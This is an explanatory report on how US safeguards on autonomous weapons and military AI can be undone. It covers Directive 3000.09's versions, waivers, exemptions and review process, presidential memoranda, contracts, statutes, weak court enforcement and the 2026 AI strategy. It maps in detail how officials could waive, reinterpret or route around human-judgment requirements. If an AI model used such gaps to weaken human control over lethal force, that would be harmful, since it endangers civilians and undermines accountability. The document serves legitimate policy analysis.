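# How durable are AI weapons safeguards written as policy rather than law

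## The kinds of rules that bind the military, and what it takes to undo each

The United States limits its use of autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence mostly through policy. Presidents and Pentagon leaders set these limits in directives and memoranda, the White House budget office adds rules for federal agencies in general, and some limits exist only in contracts with AI companies. Congress has written relatively few into statute. An official can waive, rewrite or cancel a policy, but a statute stays in force until it expires or Congress changes or repeals it. Statutes vary widely in how much protection they add, because some forbid nothing and others let an official waive them.

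Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after activation, with no more input from an operator. This definition depends on what the human does, so even an old weapon can qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably qualifies. A recent example is Russia's V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly pick and strike targets with no radio link to a pilot. The Pentagon has separate terms for weapons that leave more to people. A person watches an operator-supervised weapon and can step in. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

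A state might want limits for practical reasons. Software can react to a battlefield in ways its designers did not foresee, an adversary can hack it, and it can hit the wrong thing. Responsibility can also be hard to assign. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks and break the law of war in doing so, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. But *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States cannot match that pace by deliberating.

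Engineering no longer keeps some weapons semi-autonomous. Only doctrine and policy do, so the legal form of those limits matters more. The main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each strike.

### Rules the executive branch can undo by itself

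A directive is the Pentagon's most formal kind of internal policy. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs every directive except some organisational charters. The Pentagon, which has used "Department of War" as a second name since 2025, sets out how to cancel one in *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). The office responsible for the directive sends the proposed cancellation to the inspector general and every office that had a say in the last version. Department lawyers check that it is legal, and an official signs it. The timetable allows 51 workdays for a cancellation, 98 for a substantive change and 160 for a full reissue, so cancelling a safeguard takes about half as long as amending it.

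If no office objects, the responsible office's chief of staff may sign the cancellation. If any office objects, the signer must be at least as senior as the official who approved the directive. The responsible office can proceed despite an objection, but it must present both sides of the disagreement to the signer.

The Secretary also has faster options. One is to order an accelerated timetable. Another is to dictate the wording of a change, because the Department of War's staff guide, *Processing DoW Issuances* (2025), classes a change as administrative when it copies the Secretary's direction word for word. An administrative change to a directive needs a legal check but no round of comments, and it can alter up to a quarter of the text. A waiver, an official's decision to excuse compliance in a given case while the rule stays in force, can be even faster. A directive may name the officials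 who can grant waivers, but the Secretary can presumably grant one regardless, since the Secretary can rewrite the whole directive.

A directive stays in force when an administration leaves, but staff must review it every year for consistency with the current administration's policies. Under the rules the Department of Defense applied in 2012, a directive expired after ten years unless an official extended it. Today staff "should" update or cancel a directive within ten years, but missing that deadline has no automatic effect. These procedures do not require Congress to take part, so Congress is entitled to notice of a change only if a separate statute requires it.

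A secretary's memorandum skips the procedure altogether. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make department policy with a signature and can unmake it the same way, on the same day if need be. The Pentagon posts unclassified memoranda on its website, but only holders of a department access card can open them, and releasing one to the public takes separate approval. Outsiders may therefore never learn that a safeguard in this form has gone, or that it existed. (A directive-type memorandum, despite the name, is a different thing: a stopgap for urgent matters that lapses after two years unless officials extend it.)

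Presidents have the same freedom on a larger scale. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from Congress's research service, a President can normally revoke a predecessor's order "without delay" and without consulting the other branches. Draft orders customarily pass through the budget office and the Justice Department, but skipping those steps has no legal consequence. The government must publish orders in the Federal Register, its official gazette, except for those that bind only federal agencies and their staff, an exception that could cover many orders about weapons. Presidents use the power to revoke readily. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to post notices telling workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the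 younger Bush's order in January 2009.

For national security, Presidents often prefer memoranda to executive orders, though the memoranda's official name changes from one administration to the next. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) treats the two forms as equal in legal force, and both stay in effect after a President leaves until a successor changes or revokes them. The security memoranda differ in their secrecy, and many stay classified for years or decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019).

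The office that issued a policy, or a higher one, can rescind (cancel) it in a single sentence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, rescinds Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance" in one line. In the same document, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year, so a directive can change on the president's orders as well as by the Pentagon's own decision.

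The Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office, issues memoranda on how agencies should run themselves and can replace them at will. In April 2025 it replaced the previous administration's guidance on AI, as Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government’s Use of AI* reports. An agency's chief AI officer can now waive the safeguards for high-impact AI but must release the waiver publicly, according to the law-firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Few other forms of policy require such disclosure. The requirement has little effect on weapons, because the memorandum covers only systems outside national security.

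Contract terms, unlike all of these rules, involve a second party. If a company's contract bars some use of its AI model, the Pentagon cannot strike the clause without the company's consent, but it can end the contract. Federal contracts normally let the government terminate for default, when the company fails to perform, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the deal. In NSPM-11, the White House directs agencies to use both powers against companies with a repeated pattern of conduct contrary to its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. They must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

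### What Congress can write, and how firmly

Removing a statute takes a majority in both chambers and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber without it. For defence matters the usual vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law through which Congress sets defence policy. Codification, which means writing an existing policy into a statute, gives the policy this protection. But statutes come in several strengths:

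- A prohibition forbids the act itself, and an official who goes ahead breaks the law.
- A codified procedure makes certain steps compulsory, for instance a review by senior officials before the military fields a weapon, and leaves the outcome to those officials.
- A funding restriction bars the use of money for a stated purpose, usually for one year at a time.
- A reporting requirement obliges officials to tell Congress about a decision that they remain free to take.
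- A statement of policy declares what United States policy is, usually with no prohibition or penalty attached.

A funding restriction ends the first time Congress fails to repeat it, but Congress can keep repeating one for a long time. Richards lists twelve spending laws between 1997 and 2009 that denied money for a single legal unit in the federal personnel office, a unit that Franklin Roosevelt had provided for by executive order in 1943.

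Other statutes have an expiry date, often called a sunset, and lapse unless Congress renews them. Waivers can also weaken a statute. A law may forbid something "unless the Secretary certifies" that national security requires it, which gives an official back much of the discretion the law removed, though often with a duty to notify Congress. Congress can also specify how a rule may be ended. When it codified a series of executive orders on Russia sanctions, it set out the procedure a President must follow and the conditions that must be met to lift them.

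The Constitution also limits how far Congress can bind the President by statute. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded in their passports, because the power to recognise foreign states belongs to the President alone. A President could argue that a statutory limit on weapons similarly intrudes on the role of commander in chief, but how far that argument would succeed is unsettled. The Court accepted in *Zivotofsky* that Congress keeps control of spending, so a funding restriction, though the shortest-lived of the binding rules, may be the hardest to challenge in principle.

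### Why courts seldom enforce military policy

Courts rarely hold the Pentagon to its own rules, though doing so could in theory make up for the weakness of policy. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules, exempts military functions from the duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comment, so outsiders cannot challenge a rule on the ground that nobody consulted them. The Pentagon also keeps its directives internal. Staff who find that a draft would bind the public must remove that part and publish it as a regulation. The act lets courts review only final agency action, and only where the law has not left the matter to the agency's discretion (Congressional Research Service, 2016). The President does not count as an agency, so plaintiffs have to sue the officials who carry out a presidential order.

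NSPM-11 also ends with a standard disclaimer that it does not "create any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law".

A plaintiff also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, a causal link between the injury and the conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling would remedy the injury. The D.C. Circuit restated this test in *Paul v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2026). A citizen who discovers that officials skipped a weapons review will struggle to show such an injury. Someone harmed by the weapon can show one but then faces the political question doctrine, under which judges leave certain decisions to the elected branches. When a Yemeni family sued over relatives killed in an American drone strike, the trial court dismissed the case mainly on that ground, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal (2017).

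*Zaidan v. Trump* (2018) is closer to the case of a weapons directive, because it concerned an internal policy on lethal force. In 2013 President Obama set out a process for agencies to nominate people for targeting. Two journalists who believed they were on the resulting list asked a federal court to examine that process. The judge called it a political question that she could not decide, Courthouse News reported. She did let one of them, an American citizen, pursue a claim that he was entitled to a hearing, but that claim rested on the Constitution and not on the policy.

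However, the Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954) that an agency must follow its own regulations, at least where they protect individuals. The Court narrowed this requirement in *American Farm Lines* (1970), which, according to Casemine's summary, lets agencies relax internal housekeeping rules that give no one an important procedural benefit.

The *Paul* case shows how much a plaintiff needs to succeed under the doctrine. An airline told Ryan Paul, a pilot on a personal trip to Vietnam, to report for a drug test in Seattle the same day, then recorded his absence as a refusal. The Federal Aviation Administration accepted the airline's word without reviewing it. The D.C. Circuit held that the agency's internal handbook required a review. But Paul was an identifiable person with a career at stake, and the judges adopted his reading of an ambiguous text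 because letting a private company decide unchecked who may fly raised constitutional doubts. In *Steenholdt v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2003), an inspector of aircraft repairs lost in the same court because no breach of procedure had prejudiced his rights.

A rule requiring internal review of a new weapon seems much closer to housekeeping than to Paul's handbook, since it gives no identifiable person a procedural benefit. It is also not clear that courts will expand the *Accardi* doctrine. Mastrodimos (2023), in the *Stanford Law Review*, argues that courts already stretch it further than Supreme Court precedent allows when they use it to enforce agencies' deadlines. *Accardi* also binds an agency to a rule only while the rule exists, so it does not apply once the Secretary has cancelled the directive.

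### One rule in five forms

For example, a rule that a person must approve each strike could take any of the forms above, although Directive 3000.09 contains no such rule.

| Where the rule sits | Who has to act | Steps to remove it | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Sign new wording, which staff copy into the directive after a legal check; or cancel by the ordinary route in 51 workdays | Pentagon offices, on the ordinary route |
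| Presidential memorandum | President | Sign a new memorandum with one sentence of rescission | The agencies concerned |
| Contract term | Pentagon and company, or the Pentagon alone | Negotiate the clause away; if the company refuses, terminate the contract and buy elsewhere | The company |
| Yearly funding restriction | Nobody | Leave the clause out of the next spending law | Congress, which writes that law |
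| Permanent prohibition | Congress and President | Pass a repeal through both chambers and sign it, or override a veto | Everyone, since the votes are public |

An official who cannot remove the rule may still be able to reinterpret it, because the meanings of "approve" and "each strike" are both open to argument. If an operator approves an attack on a formation of tanks and the drones then choose among the scattered vehicles, one lawyer could argue that a person approved the strike, and another that the drones made a dozen strikes nobody approved. The prohibition in the last row is as open to reinterpretation as the directive in the first, unless Congress defines its terms.

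### Three measures of durability

A rule can remain in force but stop working, so durability needs more than one measure. Formal survival means the rule is still in force, survival of content means it still requires the same thing, and effect in practice means people follow it.

A directive can easily remain formally in place after losing its original content or its effect. The Secretary could reissue it under the same number but replace "approve each strike" with "supervise each mission", which would remove the original requirement. The Secretary could also keep the wording but waive it for every new drone, leaving the directive with no effect.

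Outsiders can look up a public directive to check whether it is still formally in force, and compare versions to see how its text has changed. Its practical effect is much harder to observe. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no known direct Pentagon statement that it has not.

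## The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

Directive 3000.09 has been in force since November 2012, through three changes of president. The Pentagon has rewritten it once, in January 2023. President Trump ordered a second rewrite in June 2026, due in early September, but three months after that deadline no new text was publicly known.

### What the 2012 directive required

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the original directive on 21 November 2012. It was the first US policy on autonomy in weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

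The 2012 directive's central requirement, which remained in the 2023 text, was that the services design autonomous weapons for appropriate levels of human judgment. The Department of Defense did not define "appropriate". In 2016, according to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting in which a force uses the weapon. The vagueness also means that an official who wants a weapon with less supervision can argue that less is appropriate in this case, without changing the requirement.

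The directive was more specific about testing. Developers had to test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody had designed. After any later software change, they had to repeat earlier tests to make sure the change had not broken a safety feature. A weapon that could not finish an attack in the time its commander intended had to break off or wait for more input from a person.

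Some weapons also needed senior review, meaning approval by top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. In 2012 the reviewers were the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive exempted semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempted supervised weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they did not select people as targets. The third exemption covered weapons that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

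The directive did not ban any weapons, though several news reports have treated it as a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* corrects this mistake, stating that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The ten-year limit and the 2017 change

The directive reached the ten-year limit on directives at the end of 2022, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon amended it on 8 May 2017, early in Trump's first term, but there is no good evidence that the amendment extended that limit. The amendment's summary describes the changes as administrative, covering titles and references. The amended text gives an effective date but no expiry date, and it does not mention an extension. At most, the amendment shows that a new administration was willing to make administrative updates to the directive without changing its substance.

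The 2023 version took effect on 25 January, about two months after the old directive's tenth anniversary. If the ten-year limit had worked automatically, the Pentagon would have had no directive on autonomous weapons for those two months. Its officials evidently did not think the old directive had lapsed, because the new version "reissues and cancels" it, and a lapsed directive would not need cancelling. The limit seems instead to have prompted the rewrite, and Lawfare presents the end of the term as the occasion for it.

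### What changed in 2023

The rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, by Breaking Defense's count. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the directive, called the rewrite "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the changes were not radical and considered the result inadequate for that reason. Klare (2023) wrote for the Arms Control Association that the new text seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal.

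A comparison of the two texts gives each of them some support.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", undefined | The same | None |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
| Limits on an attack | The time frame the commander intended | Also the geographic area and other constraints | Tighter |
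| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets | No such sentence | Slightly looser |
| Defence of crewed bases and vehicles | Exempt if supervised and local | Also exempt if the weapon sits elsewhere on a network | Looser |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt if supervised and aimed at materiel | Looser |
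| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A discrete group; a type or class of target does not count | Tighter |
| "Fielding" | Undefined | Any operational use, including through prototype projects | Tighter |
| Modified weapons | No test for when an approved weapon needs a new review | New review if algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially | Tighter |
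| Exempt weapons | No record required | Acquisition rules must require a record of why the weapon is exempt | Tighter |
| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice Chairman | Slightly looser |
| AI ethics principles | Absent | Reviewers must check for consistency with them | Tighter on paper |
| Working group and flowchart | Absent | Help officials apply the rule | None directly |
| Waiver | The three reviewers may ask; legal review excluded | Any one of four officials may ask; no exclusion | Looser |

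The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles is probably the most important loosening. Suppose the Navy fits a robotic patrol boat with a gun that picks out and fires on approaching craft while an operator watches from a distance. In 2012 that gun would have needed senior review, because the exemption for defensive weapons covered only platforms with people on board. That exemption existed because a crew under missile attack may have seconds to live, and a human cannot react quickly enough. A robotic boat has no crew to save, yet the Department of Defense gave it a broader exemption. The gun on a crewed ship is exempt only when it is there to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks", a condition missing from the exemption for robotic boats.

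The exemption also depends on the word "materiel", which the directive leaves the Pentagon's general dictionary to define. The directive does not require the target to be unoccupied. A speedboat carrying four people is arguably materiel, and a weapon that selects it as a target will kill them.

In 2012, a weapon had to meet a requirement about lost radio links to skip senior review. The 2023 text drops that explicit engineering requirement, but another rule limits the effect of the change. A weapon with any mode in which its makers intend it to act autonomously does not count as semi-autonomous for the exemption. The omission still matters because jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. CSIS describes the link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's drones because most of them crash or drift off course once an enemy cuts it.

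The Pentagon also deleted the word "human" from "human operator" throughout the definitions, but this edit is harmless because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

The five ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 apply to a weapon's AI, so they do not cover autonomous weapons that have no AI. A Pentagon official told Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive*, that not all autonomous weapons will have it. The principles also come from a separate memorandum by the Secretary of Defense, so their future does not depend on the directive alone.

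The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group includes staff from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. It does preparatory work for the senior reviewers. It also advises the services on whether a weapon needs review, but only when they ask, so a team confident that its weapon is exempt can proceed without consulting the group. The flowchart presents the exemptions as yes-or-no questions on one page, and one possible outcome is "Do not develop or field the system."

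Neither addition changes the rule's requirements, but they may have weakened its effect on developers. Lawfare argues that the original's lack of clarity had "cast a shadow" over new technology. Developers who mistake a required review for a ban will be more cautious than the text requires. By explaining the process, the Pentagon removed some of that unintended caution, which is roughly what Klare suspected.

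### How a weapon passes senior review

Suppose the Army wants a swarm of drones that will search a valley and attack any missile launcher it recognises. No operator picks the launchers, so the swarm is autonomous. It is lethal and it is not there to defend anything, so none of the exemptions fits. Under the 2023 text the Army would proceed as follows:

1. The Army sends a request to the Under Secretary for Policy, marked for the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. It must do this before formal development, which for a major programme begins at "Milestone B" in the Pentagon's buying process and for others after the preliminary design review.
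2. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, verify seven points. Among other things, the design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment and keep attacks within the intended time and area. The plan for using the swarm must account for risks to anyone and anything that is not a target, and lawyers must have finished a preliminary review.
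3. If all three approve, the Army develops and tests the swarm.
4. Before fielding, the Army applies again. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the research chief, and the reviewers verify seven points about the finished weapon. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.
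5. If all three approve again, the Army may field the swarm. If engineers later retrain it to hunt supply lorries, the change of target probably sends it back to the start.

Much activity does not require review. Laboratories can build and study an autonomous weapon before formal development without approval from anyone on this list, and units can use one in exercises and experiments, which do not count as fielding. The directive sets no deadline for the reviewers and does not require them to publish their decisions.

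Whether a weapon needs senior review also depends on how its makers intend it to be used, and it may be capable of more than that. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If the makers intend only that use, the drone needs no senior review. The directive bars field commanders from using or modifying such a weapon to operate autonomously without approval, but the change could require only different settings and orders, with no new hardware for anyone to notice.

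### The waiver for urgent military need

Under a one-sentence waiver clause, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive senior review in "cases of urgent military need" if any one of the four officials who take part in the review requests it.

The 2012 waiver clause named the three reviewers and joined them with "and", which most naturally means that they had to request a waiver together. A reviewer who opposed a waiver could perhaps have blocked the request by refusing to join it. Today the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could request one over the objections of all three under secretaries. The 2012 clause also required an urgent military "operational" need, but the Pentagon dropped the word "operational" in 2023.

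The 2012 clause also explicitly ruled out waiving the requirement for a legal review. That exception is gone, so the Deputy Secretary can now excuse the senior reviewers from checking that lawyers have examined the weapon. The lawyers must still examine it, because a separate paragraph requires the services to carry out legal reviews of all the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they buy or modify. The waiver clause does not cover that paragraph, the standard of human judgment, the testing requirements or the duty to follow the law of war. On paper, a weapon with a waiver must therefore meet nearly all the same standards as any other, but senior officials do not have to check that it does.

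The directive does not define "urgent" or set an end date for waivers. It does not require the Deputy Secretary to write down reasons or tell anyone outside the department. Congress has since legislated on these waivers in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, in a provision that the Institute for Law & AI considers notable.

### What the public knows about reviews and waivers

The Pentagon has released no known count of the reviews it has held or the waivers it has granted. DefenseScoop describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and which weapons it has reviewed. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the service noted that the Pentagon is not publicly known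 to use any frontier AI model in such a weapon.

This is consistent with very different histories. Reviewers may have turned weapons down, or approved several in secret. They may also have seen hardly any, because programme managers prefer to design weapons that count as semi-autonomous and so avoid two rounds of questions from senior Pentagon officials. In that case the directive would be deterring the development of autonomous weapons fairly well, though nobody outside the Pentagon could tell.

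Officials have not made the policy clearer. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That phrase usually means that a human approves each attack, which the directive does not require. If it did, the senior reviewers would have no autonomous weapons to consider. The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch the weapon, or may have been describing a practice stricter than the rule. Such a practice would be valuable, but the Pentagon could drop it without changing the directive.

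The nearest thing to outside evidence on compliance with Directive 3000.09 concerns the Pentagon's more general AI guidelines. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported for NPR in October that officials told a congressional watchdog that weapons and other AI projects do not always follow those guidelines closely. This does not establish that anyone broke the directive, but it makes it harder to assume that an internal rule is working just because it exists.

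### The order of June 2026

Trump's order of 5 June gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. That is about 62 workdays, well under half the time the Pentagon's normal timetable allows for a complete reissue.

The order, a short passage in a longer memorandum on AI in national security, does not settle whether the new text should be stricter or looser. The White House asked for an update that keeps up with AI, respects the chain of command and fits the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing, so drafters could cite it in support of either a stricter or a looser directive.

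The yearly review is in addition to the one every directive already gets. It is meant to keep the directive current with AI, and CSIS welcomes it as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It also gives officials who dislike a safeguard a regular opportunity to remove it.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked for answers by 26 June:

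1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, whether a weapon causes it or an AI system that recommends targets?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allied bases and airspace?
3. How is it balancing speed against the danger that an enemy will manipulate a weapon into killing friendly troops or civilians?
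4. What protects civilians in the countries that host American forces?
5. Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and how often?
6. Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's unit for such weapons, have its own staff for it?

In the letter, Gallego makes a military case for caution. He argues that an enemy who tricked a hastily fielded drone into attacking a village near an American base might get the base closed, which would help the enemy more than destroying the drone. He did not ask how many reviews the Pentagon had held or how many waivers it had granted, although questions about numbers are harder to answer with generalities. When NOTUS spoke to him the following week, he had received no reply, but his deadline had not yet passed.

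Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and that he and his colleagues had written the current text to adapt to new technology. He still wanted Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, raised a difficulty with fixed rules of any kind, saying that a policy on AI may be out of date six months after officials write it. That is a fair argument for keeping technical detail in a directive, but a weaker one against a law on who decides to use force, since that question does not change with each new model.

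### The dispute over definitions

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the update to cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. They start from the directive's own definition, which focuses on the human's role. Command software can already combine sensor feeds and assign targets to drones. Once commanders let it decide what to strike and when without human intervention, it meets that definition because it selects and engages targets itself. But people still think of a drone or a missile when they read the definition. Bondar and Mande would therefore count any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is built into a munition or runs on a server and commands a thousand munitions.

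On a strict reading, the 2023 text may already cover much of this. Drones that attack targets chosen by software cannot be semi-autonomous, because the definition requires an operator, meaning a person, to have chosen the targets. However, the 2023 text excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", words that the 2012 version lacked, and a Pentagon lawyer could try to argue that this exclusion covers command software. An explicit definition would prevent that argument.

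The proposal would cover too many systems, though. Bondar and Mande say the directive would reach any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much wider than their definition. A program that sorts satellite images can lead to a kill. If every such tool needed two approvals from three of the busiest people in the Pentagon, the reviewers would either delay the tools or stop reading the submissions. Neither outcome would suit CSIS, which wants the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now.

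Even the narrower definition would not cover software that only advises. According to NOTUS, American forces early in the war with Iran mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data, reportedly out of date, labelled a military facility. If a person selected that target, the weapon was not autonomous and senior review did not apply, however much the person relied on a computer.

Noah Tan asks for less in Just Security, arguing that the existing definitions need an update and not an overhaul. He wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group", the phrase that separates many semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. He infers from the directive's examples that a category such as "any armored vehicle" would be too broad. The glossary rules out a general class of targets outright, and even a particular model of tank. It leaves a gap, though,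 when a group the operator selected breaks up before the drones arrive. The directive already ties each attack to a time and an area, so drafters could also make the selection of a group lapse once the targets scatter or a time limit expires.

Tan also asks where AI "agents" fit, meaning software that plans and carries out several steps by itself and works alongside human staff. The current categories describe weapons, but such an agent might handle every step before the shot without firing a weapon.

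These definitions matter more to the directive's durability than the famous phrase about human judgment does. If the Pentagon let "armoured vehicles in this valley" count as a specific target group, many weapons that now need senior review would immediately be classed as semi-autonomous. The review process, the seven points and the standard of human judgment would remain but apply to fewer weapons.

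### After the deadline

The 3 September deadline passed without a public update, and a search of public sources up to 5 December 2026 found no new version. The Pentagon may have finished one and kept it internal, although it cleared both earlier versions for public release. The order sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and the 2023 text presumably stays in force until it is replaced. If the Pentagon did miss the deadline, the safeguard has survived for now because the rewrite is late.

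The Pentagon is moving ahead with its plans to use these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memorandum of 30 November sets 7 January 2027 as the latest date for naming the commander to the President and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. According to the memorandum, if Congress does not pass the legislation sought for the project, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

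The 2023 directive would bind the new command, and the command's weapons would need approval, but no paragraph requires its commander to submit them for senior review. The directive places that duty on the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. Other combatant commands have duties only about how they use weapons. The new command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", which probably means that it could also develop and buy them itself. An update to the directive could assign the duty in one line, or leave it unclear.

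### How durable the directive has been

The best evidence for the directive's durability is that it has stayed in force under the same number for fourteen years. The second Trump administration left it alone for more than sixteen months before ordering any change. But the directive has been easy to comply with. It bans nothing, most weapons fall outside senior review, and officials can request a waiver when the need is urgent. As far as outsiders can tell, no administration has had to cancel it to get a weapon it wanted, so its survival is weak evidence that it could withstand a leader whose plans it blocked.

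The directive's content has mostly survived too. Both versions require appropriate levels of human judgment, in the same terms, and senior officials still review weapons twice. The 2023 rewrite made the rule clearer and in several places stricter, but it also dropped the review requirement for defending uncrewed vehicles and made waivers easier to request. Those two changes loosened the rule for robotic fleets and urgent programmes, where demand was likely to grow. Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to have seen the text that will determine whether the content survives 2026.

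The directive's effect in practice is unknown. The Pentagon could change that by publishing the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year, without naming any weapons.

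## The Pentagon's AI ethics principles and the January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon adopted five AI ethics principles in February 2020. They cover every use of AI, from office software to target recognition, while Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put speed first and redefined "responsible AI". He did not cancel the principles, but a month later seven of the ten positions on the team that applies them were vacant.

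### What the principles asked of a weapons programme

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, spent 15 months developing the principles. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) gives the official wording. The last column applies each principle to an imaginary drone that hunts missile launchers.

| Principle | What it requires | For the drone |
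|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI | People answer for building it and for sending it out |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Developers check whether it mistakes lorries for launchers more often in some countries than in others |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation | After a bad strike, investigators can find out which images engineers trained it on |
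| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and the department tests it within them throughout its life | A drone that passed its tests in a desert needs new ones before the Army uses it in a city |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves | Operators can stop it when it goes after the wrong vehicles |

A tester can check whether a system meets the last two principles, but "appropriate levels" and "deliberate steps" leave much more to the assessor's judgment. No principle sets a pass mark or names an official who must approve the result, so they needed further guidance to have much effect.

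That guidance came in stages, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set six priority areas. In 2022 the Pentagon divided these into 64 tasks in its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, was to write policy and tools, and the military services were to do most of the work with their own staff.

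The main tool, which CDAO announced in its *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), is a set of questions that project teams use to assess themselves. As late as December 2025, CDAO promised on its web page *Responsible AI* that the department did not develop or deploy AI unless it was aligned with the principles. Self-assessment is a weak way to keep such a promise, since the people answering the questions usually want the project to go ahead.

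### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

In a six-page strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven flagship projects. One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Another develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend.

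| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
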